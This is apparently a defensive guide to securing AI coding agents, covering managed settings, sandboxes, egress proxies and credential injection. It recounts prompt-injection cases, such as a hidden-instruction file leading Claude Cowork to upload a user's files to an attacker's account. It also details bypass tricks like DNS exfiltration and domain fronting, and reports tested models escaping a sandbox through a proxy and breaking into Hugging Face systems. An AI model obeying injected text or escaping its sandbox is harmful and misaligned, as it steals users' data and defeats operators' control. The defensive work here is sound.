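Approval is a weak safeguard here because people who see many prompts get used to clicking yes. The change may look minor even though its effects last for many sessions and can spread to everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA adds that hooks and tool server start commands often run outside the agent's sandbox. An agent that can write a hook from inside the sandbox may therefore be able to run commands outside it.

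The operating system has to enforce the rule against changing the settings. If the agent application only checks its own file-editing tool, the agent can write a short script that changes them, and the application can't control what the script does once it starts. File permissions or a sandbox can block changes made through either the tool or a script.

Administrators need to protect files in several places. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) lists a user-wide settings file for Claude Code and three project files. Protecting these files is inconvenient for the many developers who like to have the agent update its own instruction file or set up a new tool server. They can let the agent propose the text and then paste it in themselves, which is slower but gives them a reason to read it.

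### Locking settings centrally

A developer, or an attacker who controls the developer's account, can still weaken a file that is protected from the agent. Companies can set some rules from outside that account. For Claude Code, Anthropic provides templates for deploying managed settings through Jamf, Intune and Group Policy, which companies use to configure many computers at once. Only administrators should be able to change the managed file.

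PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes three of the most useful controls:

- `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from the user or the project.
- `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from user and project settings, so a hook like Mini Shai-Hulud's would not run.
- `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` applies only the administrator's list of permitted servers. Users can still add other servers to their settings, but the list decides which ones they can use.

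Codex has a comparable file, `requirements.toml`.

These rules do not always apply when the agent runs somewhere else. Anthropic's *managed settings* documentation describes this for Cowork, a mode of Claude Desktop that can use Claude Code. On the user's own machine, Claude Code reads the device's policy by default. If the company requires Cowork to run in a full virtual machine, the policy file is missing inside it, and remote sessions on Anthropic's machines have no device policy. A company that adopts the stronger isolation could therefore lose its hook and permission rules without noticing.

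### Removing secrets and limiting software

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took long-lived keys from command-line arguments or environment variables. These keys often came from a configuration file that the host application stored insecurely. A thief who copies one can use it until somebody revokes it.

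If a service supports OAuth, the server can use a short-lived token with limited permissions instead. For other services, a company can keep the key in a secrets manager, or behind a credential proxy that adds the key to requests without exposing it to the agent. Old copies may remain in settings, backups or session transcripts after a key is moved, so the administrator should also revoke it and issue a new one.

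Allowing only approved software makes it harder for a malicious installer or package to run. The company can provide agent applications through its own software catalogue and tool servers through an internal registry of checked versions. Approval by program name is weaker for general-purpose tools such as Python, because once Python is approved, any Python script can run, including the home-made agent that Canale and Soulis tested.

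OpenClaw's list of permitted commands had a similar weakness. OpenClaw identified each command from its text, and attackers found they could get around this by splitting a command across lines, shortening an option that the filter matched only by its full name, or using BusyBox, a single program that can act as many others. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of flaws to this design, and 77 of the 470 advisories concerned the component that enforces command rules. Limits on which files and network addresses a process can reach are more dependable, because they apply however the attacker writes the command.

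### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after compromising several engineers' computers. The public accounts describe the intrusions well enough to learn from, but they don't explain how the attackers used Binance's internal AI tool.

According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the first intrusion came in June, when an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* cites a person familiar with the incident as saying that the fake version appeared in a search advertisement. Binance noticed the intrusion, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on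 its wallet systems.

In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool and contacted the attackers' server. Binance's endpoint security software did not detect the malware at the time, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*.

On October 20, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one, they found permission to deploy containers (packaged programs that run on the company's servers). The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* cites a report that this permission was a token stored on the machine. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container whose script launched the theft.

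An approved source for coding tools could have stopped the June download, and a deployment token that expired quickly or needed a second person's approval would have been less useful in October. ITPro writes that the AI tool had a flaw, but the coverage does not describe the flaw or the tool's access, so it offers no comparable lesson. Reports also differ on the result. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the attackers gained control of the engineers' wallets, while The Block and iTnews say it was their computers. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that security executive Ori Segal considered the other steps conventional, including the infected package manager, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions.

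### Why endpoint detection struggles with agents

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records events such as new processes, file changes and network connections, and raises an alert when they resemble an attack. A document editor that starts a shell is suspicious, for example, but coding agents and ordinary development tools start shells routinely. The command `npm install` downloads packages from the internet and may run their scripts through a shell.

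Canale and Soulis formalise the difficulty by describing a running program *p* by its behaviour, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes the processes the program starts and the timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give both the same result, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If one is an agent and the other an ordinary script, the detector misclassifies one of them.

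They solve this by adding identity, mainly the name or address of the model service that the program contacts. That helps find agents nobody approved, but it does not reveal when an attacker has misled an approved one, because the misled agent is still the same signed program, contacts the same model provider and starts the same shell. Timing may offer further clues, but Canale and Soulis leave a timing-based detector to future work.

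A security team has a better chance of detecting suspicious activity if it looks at what the agent's commands touch. An agent working on a login bug has little reason to open the developer's private keys, change its own hooks or contact an unfamiliar address. If the earlier hardening steps forbid these actions, a blocked attempt is a much clearer alert than another shell command. The team can then compare the alert with the task the developer gave the agent.

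### When the attacker already controls the machine

Hardening makes a break-in less likely and can confine an intruder to a single account. It offers little protection once an attacker controls the operating system, which enforces file permissions and separates accounts. Such an attacker can rewrite the managed settings, read the agent's tokens from memory, and switch off the endpoint detection software or feed it false information. Keeping secrets off the machine still protects them from a search of its disk, and short-lived tokens limit how long an attacker can use any they steal.

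An attacker with only the user's account can also avoid some controls. Managed settings restrict the agent application, but the attacker can copy its token and use it in another program that ignores those settings. The service that accepts the token therefore needs its own limits.

### Checking that the settings hold

Someone who checks only the settings file can misjudge what an agent is allowed to run. Kapner and colleagues' scanner first counted permission to use the search command `find` as permission to run anything, because `find` can launch other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, its wildcard approvals exclude that use, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A second program, written to check the scanner, had made the same mistake.

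An administrator can avoid this by signing in to a spare laptop as an ordinary developer and testing the running application with harmless files. The tests below are worth repeating after each update and in every virtual machine or remote service where the agent runs.

| Protection | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Add a tool server through a project's `.mcp.json` and leave a small home-made agent running | Both appear in the inventory |
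| Patches | Compare installed versions with the fixed ones, such as Dive 0.13.0 and TypeScript SDK 1.24.0 | Nothing older remains |
| Link installation | Open a test link that adds a local server | The client shows the full command and waits |
| Separate account | Have the agent open a dummy file in the developer's home folder | The operating system refuses |
| Configuration files | Ask the agent to add a harmless hook, first directly and then through a script, and approve every prompt | The file stays the same |
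| Managed settings | Add a hook and an unlisted server by hand, then start a session | Neither runs |
| Secrets | Search settings, environment variables and transcripts for keys | No long-lived key turns up |
| Approved software | Try to install an unlisted program and an unapproved version of a tool server | Both installations fail |
| Endpoint detection | Have the agent read a decoy key and contact a test address | The security team gets an alert that names the agent's process |

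## Choosing and configuring a sandbox

A separate low-privilege account keeps the agent out of the developer's home folder, but the agent can still change anything in the project and contact any address on the internet. A sandbox can set narrower limits, sometimes for a single command, and many sandboxes need no administrator rights. In an informal survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. These users came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough indication.

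### Why checks inside the agent application are not enough

Suppose the coding assistant tries to run `npm test` to check its fix for the login bug. The agent application finds the command on its list of permitted commands and allows it. The command starts a test runner, which starts other programs, and one of those reads the developer's private login key. The application checked only the original command and, as NVIDIA explains, cannot monitor a subprocess once it has started. Attackers use this to reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one.

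The operating system is better placed to enforce limits, because a program can open a file or a network connection only by making a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Rules in the kernel apply to every such request, and child processes inherit them. If the rules forbid reading the login key, neither the test runner nor any process it starts can read it.

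Asking the developer to approve each command has the same weakness as the list. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, shell command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts and showed signs of approval fatigue within weeks. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness.

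Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures measure interruptions, so they show that a sandbox makes agents more convenient to use but provide little evidence of how well it stops attacks.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

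Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's software a malicious program can attack from inside. That software, together with whatever enforces the rules, is the sandbox's trusted computing base.

The lightest sandboxes run commands as ordinary processes on the host's kernel and restrict what they can ask for. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile that lists permitted files and connections. Linux offers several building blocks:

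- Bubblewrap uses namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, other processes and the network. A folder left out of that view does not exist as far as the process is concerned.
- Landlock lets a process permanently limit the file paths and network ports that it and its children can use.
- Seccomp filters system calls by type, which closes off parts of the kernel that the program does not need.

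*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) shows how to combine Landlock and seccomp. Landlock enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders are writable. Seccomp blocks risky system calls that Landlock does not cover. A supervisor outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on what the program is doing at that moment, such as which address it is trying to contact.

If Sandlock's supervisor read the address, approved it and let the original call continue, another thread in the program could change the address before the kernel read it again. To avoid this race, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. On the researchers' workstation, the whole arrangement added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time.

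Containers, such as Docker's, also use namespaces and share the host's kernel. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that people often run MCP servers in containers for convenience, but warns against relying on a container as a strong security boundary. It suggests adding gVisor, SELinux or Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine.

A Linux flaw disclosed in 2026, CVE-2026-31431, shows the danger of a shared kernel. Red Hat (2026) explains that it lets an unprivileged program corrupt the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which containers share. A 732-byte script does this reliably, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw among the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Even a perfectly configured container depends on the host's administrator to install the kernel fix.

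A sandbox's security also depends on its configuration. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example of a hardened container that runs as an ordinary user, has no special privileges or external network, keeps its system files read-only, and has caps on memory and the number of processes. Giving the container access to Docker's control socket can undo all of this, because a program inside can then use Docker to take over the host.

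gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. It is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so an attacker must first break gVisor and then has only limited access to the host's kernel. Pure computation runs at full speed, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Installing thousands of small JavaScript files is likely to suffer.

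A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to reach the host, an attacker has to break the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the devices it simulates. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with few simulated devices. Firecracker, the best-known software for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, so it takes longer to start, and it usually exposes more simulated hardware. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the hypervisor's quality.

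WebAssembly, which the SandScope scanner can use, has no kernel of its own. The runtime that executes the program is an ordinary process on the host's kernel. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a framework for grading sandboxes, warns that a memory error in this kind of language-level sandbox can compromise the host process. Most of the real tool servers that Tan and colleagues tried were not available as WebAssembly.

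| Sandbox | Kernel the program uses | Main cost | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | The host's | Very little overhead | macOS kernel and the profile |
| Bubblewrap | The host's | About 30 ms to start | Linux kernel and the launch settings |
| Landlock and seccomp (Sandlock) | The host's | About 6 ms to start | Linux kernel, rules and supervisor |
| Docker container | The host's | About 300 ms to start | Linux kernel, Docker and its settings |
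| gVisor | A substitute, which uses part of the host's | About 200 ms to start; slow file access | gVisor and the part of the host's kernel it uses |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | About 100 ms to start | Hypervisor, simulated devices and host kernel |
| Full virtual machine | Its own | Full system start-up, more memory | Hypervisor, more simulated devices and host kernel |
| WebAssembly | None directly | Program must be compiled for it | Runtime, the functions it offers and host kernel |

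The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng's comparison, in which Docker ran without administrator rights. They matter most if every command gets a new sandbox, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. A developer who keeps one container or virtual machine open for the whole session waits for start-up only once. On a Mac, Docker runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel, not the Mac's.

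For supervised work on familiar code, a process sandbox is a sensible default because developers will tolerate it. A separate kernel is worth the extra overhead when the agent runs unattended or handles code from strangers. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for this reason, although it puts file and network restrictions first.

### A file policy for a coding agent

A good file policy lets the agent do its job without asking and refuses nearly everything else. For the login bug, the agent needs to edit the project and run its tests, which leads to the following rules:

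| Location | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Project source code and tests | Yes | Yes |
| A temporary folder for this user | Yes | Yes |
| Agent settings, instruction files, editor tasks and Git hooks in the project | Yes | No |
| Files in the project that hold keys, such as `.env` | No | No |
| The rest of the home folder, including login keys and other projects | No | No |
| System programs and libraries | Yes | No |
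| Everything else | No | No |

NVIDIA would let users approve individual exceptions to the last rule, but not to a central list of forbidden files. For example, if the agent needs a specific key to fetch code from GitLab, an administrator can allow that file and keep the rest of the folder blocked.

Claude Code's sandbox matches most of the write rules by default. Its read rules are much looser. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user forbids it. A project's `.claude/settings.json` could tighten this as follows:

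```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": ["."],
      "denyWrite": ["./.env", "./CLAUDE.md", "./AGENTS.md"]
    }
  }
}
```

When read rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so the project stays readable inside the forbidden home folder and `.env` stays unreadable inside the project. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the dot in `allowRead` refers to the project only if the rule is in the project's settings. In the user's own settings, it would refer to `~/.claude`, and the agent could not read the project's code. Developers who keep compilers or package caches in their home folder will need to allow those folders as well.

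The example does not have to list most configuration files, because Claude Code already stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings, hooks and skills, the project's tool server list, shell startup files, VS Code's settings folder and Git hooks. These include both places where the Mini Shai-Hulud malware hid its startup commands. The editor Zed does not even let its agent ask for permission to write to `.git`, because a hook placed there would run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's list of protected files does not include CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so the example adds them to follow NVIDIA's rule.

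Links and new folders can create gaps in such a policy. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside the project can lead to a private file outside it. The sandbox must work out where the link leads before it checks the path. On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime builds its default list of protected files when it starts. If the agent then copies another repository into the project, the list does not cover that repository's hooks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens. After an unattended session on Linux, the developer should inspect anything the agent created before opening it in an ordinary editor.

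### What still runs outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox restricts only the shell commands that the model requests and the processes those commands start. Hooks, local tool servers and several helper programs still run with the user's full access.

The agent's built-in file tools also run outside the sandbox and follow the application's permission rules, so the `denyRead` lines above do not stop Claude Code's Read tool from opening `.env`. A permission rule that denies reading the file is better because Claude Code applies it to both the Read tool and sandboxed commands.

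Some commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside, the model may ask to retry it outside. The user usually sees a prompt, but if an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without one. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries. Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox, which is risky if the command runs a file that the agent can edit. The agent could change the file and then run it with the user's full access.

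Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and does not support native Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead. Companies can manage these settings centrally, which also prevents a downloaded project from loosening many of them.

The more thorough remedy is to put the whole agent application inside a boundary, including its file tools, hooks and local tool servers. A container or virtual machine can do this, and so can Anthropic's sandbox runtime, with the command `srt claude`. The runtime can also contain a single tool server. However, the runtime starts even if its usual settings file is missing, so a successful launch does not show that the intended rules are in force.

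Sandboxing the whole application makes the configuration rule harder to follow, because the application needs to write to its own folder, `~/.claude`, to save its state. Unless the user separately protects the settings in that folder, a misled agent could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code normally.

Running one sandbox inside another does not always combine their protections. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* reports that Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox runs in a reduced mode inside containers, while Cursor's sandbox needs host features that a container may not provide. A team that wants both layers has to test the inner sandbox in the environment where it will run.

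### How Anthropic isolates three products

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of its main agent products, based partly on whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and gives each session a temporary filesystem. This sandbox protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. Because the code never runs on the user's machine, the agent cannot work on files that exist only there.

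Claude Code has to work on those files. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and relies on the developer to understand the permission prompts that remain. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. Watching works less well as commands become more complicated or several agents run at once.

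Claude Cowork is for general office work, and many of its users cannot read shell commands. Anthropic therefore put it in a full virtual machine that could access only the folder the user selected and the `.claude` folder, and kept the user's credentials outside. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option suits someone who wants help with documents but worries about losing them.

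In the first version, the program that sends text to the model and carries out its requests also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user could not use Cowork, so Anthropic moved this program to the host and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code. However, security now also depends on the program on the host working correctly.

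Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates broke them, and some needed a database or another program on the user's computer. The move conflicts with CoSAI's advice that servers that access the host should always run in a sandbox. Administrators have to decide which local servers to allow, and should treat them like any other software installed on the machine.

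Cowork's isolation also prevents security teams' endpoint detection software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but does not replace live monitoring.

Anthropic describes a failure at Claude Code's trust boundary that was unrelated to the strength of the sandbox. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code prompts them to choose whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let a project's code run before the developer had answered. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change. Claude Code read the repository's settings at startup and ran a hook it found there before displaying the prompt.

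Hooks run outside the command sandbox, so turning the sandbox on would not have contained this hook. Anthropic fixed the problem by waiting for the developer's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. More broadly, Anthropic found that established components such as gVisor and seccomp held up, while code it had written around them failed. That is a good reason to build on a mature sandbox and keep custom additions small.

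### Grading and testing a boundary

Capable models have already escaped sandboxes that had configuration mistakes or unpatched flaws, as TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* discusses. Buyers and administrators therefore need to know more than whether a product has a sandbox. A taxonomy published in March 2026 offers one way to compare sandboxes. Its original announcement, georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4.

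| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A program with the user's full access |
| 1 | The program can ignore or bypass the rule | A proxy setting that the program need not follow |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the rule, and an operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock, Seatbelt or seccomp |
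| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox | A microVM with a kernel of its own |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures granularity, or how finely the user can set the rules. The taxonomy rates the file boundary of E2B, a cloud service that uses Firecracker, at 4 for strength and 1 for granularity. Claude Code's file boundary scores 3 on both. On the network layer, Claude Code scores 3 for strength and E2B scores 2. Both score only 1 for credentials. According to the announcement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials is a common setup that gives a false sense of security.

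The scoring rules are useful even without the published scores. One rule caps a layer's score at 1 if the sandbox has an escape hatch. On a strict reading, Claude Code's score of 3 for separation from the host is justified only if the user has turned off the option to retry commands outside the sandbox.

Single-digit scores also hide some differences. Landlock and gVisor both score 3 for separation from the host, although gVisor exposes much less of the host's kernel. Anthropic's deployment guide rates gVisor as equal to virtual machines. The taxonomy also advises combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This advice is optimistic, given the problems with running sandboxes inside containers.

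Most published scores rest on documentation. The taxonomy calls such scores preliminary and recommends trying to bypass the sandbox. The project includes a test program for this. An administrator can also learn a good deal by testing with harmless files. The agent has to run the tests, because commands a person types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry a blocked action outside the sandbox, the tester should decline.

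- Ask the agent to create a file in the home folder, first with a direct command and then through a script. The operating system should refuse both.
- Put a fake key in the home folder and try to read it through a shell command, the agent's file tool and a local tool server. These often have different protections, so one refusal does not settle the others.
- Put a link to the fake key inside the project and ask the agent to open it.
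- Ask the agent to add a harmless Git hook to the project, then to a repository that it has copied during the session.
- On a spare Linux machine, remove bubblewrap and start the agent. If the company requires a sandbox, the agent should not start.
- Compare the kernel version inside the sandbox with the host's. A container on Linux will show the same one. A virtual machine has its own, though the version number can happen to match.

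These tests find configuration mistakes but cannot show that the kernel or hypervisor would withstand a skilled attack, so both need updating promptly even when every test passes.

### The boundary faces one way

All of these sandboxes protect the machine from the agent. In Prasakis's threat model, the danger at the boundary between sandbox and host comes from inside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng likewise trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent application, and exclude attackers who already have high privileges on the machine.

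An attacker who controls the developer's account can start the agent without its sandbox. An attacker who controls the operating system can change the sandbox's rules. A virtual machine doesn't help either, because the host can normally read its memory and the files it uses.

Protecting the agent from its host requires hardware such as a TEE. CoSAI recommends combining TEEs with sandboxes, and a misled agent inside a TEE would still need limits on what it could reach.

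## Limiting network access and keeping credentials out of the sandbox

The file policy for the login bug keeps the agent away from the developer's keys, but the agent still has to read the project's source code, which may be worth stealing. The sandbox's network rules determine whether a misled agent can send that code to an attacker. An attacker can also use an open connection to send commands to the machine. NVIDIA therefore counts egress control among its mandatory protections for coding agents.

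### Why file and network rules need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network access because a gap in either can defeat the other. If a command can read the developer's login keys and contact any address, it can send the keys to an outside server. If the network is blocked but the agent can write to any file, it can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with network access.

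An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why the model's own judgement is not enough to protect credentials. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the rate may not hold for others. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect. A rule blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

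### How an egress proxy handles a request

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes network connections for the programs inside. Suppose the agent runs `npm install` and needs a package from `registry.npmjs.org`:

1. The sandbox starts with no direct route to the internet. A container can run with its network switched off, and a microVM can run without an external network interface. The only way out is a local channel to the proxy.
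2. The npm program reads the proxy's address from an environment variable and asks the proxy to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. It does not look up the registry's address itself.
3. The proxy compares the name with its rules. In Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, a rule that denies a domain overrides any rule that allows it, according to Docker's *Policies*.
4. If the rules allow the domain, the proxy looks up its address, connects and passes the traffic along. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

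The first step, removing the direct route to the internet, makes the others enforceable. Some programs ignore the proxy variable, including Node.js's `fetch()` by default, as Anthropic notes. Their connections fail without a direct route, but would otherwise bypass the rules, as could malware. In a cloud deployment, Anthropic recommends a private network with no internet gateway and a firewall that lets the agent contact only the proxy.

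Domain name system (DNS) lookups, which translate names into network addresses, also need restricting because they can carry data out even if no web connection follows. For example, a malicious program can encode part of a stolen key as a subdomain and look up `c2VjcmV0.attacker.example`. The query eventually reaches the attacker's name server, which records it.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the allowlist in Docker Sandboxes covered web traffic, but the sandbox's DNS server forwarded every lookup to the host without checking it. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.33.0. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted resolvers (the servers that answer DNS queries). That helps if the resolver filters queries, but one that forwards every query will still deliver any data hidden in it to the attacker. It is safer to refuse lookups for any domain that is not on the allowlist.

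With an ordinary HTTPS connection, the proxy can read the host name that the program supplied but not the encrypted request. A malicious program can exploit this through domain fronting. It names an allowed site on a shared hosting network, then requests a different site on that network inside the encrypted connection. Docker describes this weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying.

A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names. The administrator first installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept it. The proxy then decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. This adds the work of managing certificates, and the proxy can read everything that passes through it, including passwords.

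### What a permitted domain still allows

Anthropic learned from an outside report that a correct domain check can still let stolen files through. Claude Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to use the model, so its allowlist included that domain. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because the domain was approved, and the files went to the attacker's account.

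Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it lets code in the sandbox use every function at that domain. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and accepts only requests with the session's own token. This proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic placed the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of other API clients. The usual advice is to keep a proxy outside the sandbox, and code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to interfere with this one.

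Checking the type of request allows tighter control. In Claude Code's web version, the sandbox has only a limited credential for a proxy that handles Git, the version-control system. The proxy checks the repository and branch, and attaches the real GitHub token only if the request is allowed. The agent can save its fix for the login bug to the agreed branch but cannot push the code to a stranger's repository.

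| What the rule checks | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Allow `api.anthropic.com` | Code uploads files to an attacker's account there |
| Account | Accept only this session's token at that domain | Code misuses anything the token permits |
| Type of request | Allow pushes only to one branch of one repository | Code hides a secret in a permitted push |

Domain rules work for any website. The other two usually require the proxy to decrypt the traffic, and someone has to write rules for each service. That effort makes most sense for services that accept uploads, such as the model provider, the code host and cloud storage.

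A permitted service may also have its own network connections. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026, models it was testing in an environment that could contact only a package proxy reached the internet through that proxy. The models then broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

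A sandbox can therefore indirectly reach anything that the services it may contact can reach. A company that gives its agents an internal package server should allow that server to connect only to the registries it copies from, and should patch the server as promptly as the sandbox.

### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

Even with good network rules, an API key inside the sandbox is exposed to every program there. Credential injection keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to requests as they leave.

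Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes keep real keys out of the sandbox. The agent has only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends a request to its model provider, a proxy on the host matches the domain to a service and fetches the real key from the operating system's password store. The proxy then writes the key into the request's authentication header and forwards the request. A misled agent that prints or copies its settings therefore exposes only the placeholder.

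This would also weaken an attack like Forever Security's on Claude Code, which redirected requests to the researchers' server and collected the login token from them. If the whole application ran behind a proxy that added the token only to requests for familiar addresses, that server would receive a placeholder instead.

The agent can still use a credential it cannot read. If a GitHub token permits deleting repositories, a misled agent can request a deletion and the proxy will authenticate it. The same applies to SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines and code hosts. Docker lets sandboxed code request signatures from the host's keys without copying them. Docker warned in August 2026 that keeping a key file out of reach does not make the key unusable, as reported in Japanese by @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*. Each credential should therefore permit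 only what the task needs.

Secrets can also enter the sandbox through agent configurations, project files and environment variables. A third-party agent configuration can include a request for Docker to pass in a real login token, and a key saved in a project file is readable wherever the project is. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* removes environment variables that look like credentials before the agent starts.

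Another option is to give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and holds the credential. For example, the agent calls the tool to push a branch, and the tool logs in to GitHub. This avoids decrypting traffic, but each service needs its own tool, and the tool must resist malicious requests from the agent.

Injection protects the secret from the agent but not from an attacker who has compromised the host. On a Linux machine without a password store, Docker keeps secrets in a file protected only by file permissions, so an attacker who controls the developer's account can read them.

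### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

On November 30, 2026, Docker patched a flaw that could make its proxy send real keys to an attacker. The flaw involved third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can download. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, discovered the flaw and described it in the firm's *CVE-2026-136998*.

When a developer first approved a kit's use of a credential, Docker recorded the service and the domains that could receive the key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless kit, wait for approval, and then release an update that named a different server. Docker's proxy would add the developer's real key to requests for that server without asking again, although Docker's documentation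 said the software would ask for approval if a kit requested a new domain.

SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the policy log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key, which made the theft hard to spot afterwards. A network allowlist may not help either, because a kit can include its own rules. Docker says its cloud sandboxes add the kit's allow rules to the user's, though a deny rule still blocks any destination it covers.

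The flaw affected 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, in versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key, and PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval without a destination as missing. Users should upgrade, review their approvals and replace any key that may have leaked.

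The proxy must therefore accept only approved pairs of credential and destination, and check the pair every time it adds a credential. This would stop an attacker's credential from going to an approved destination, as happened in Anthropic's case, and a developer's credential from going to an attacker's destination, as could happen in Docker's.

### What to allow, ask about and block

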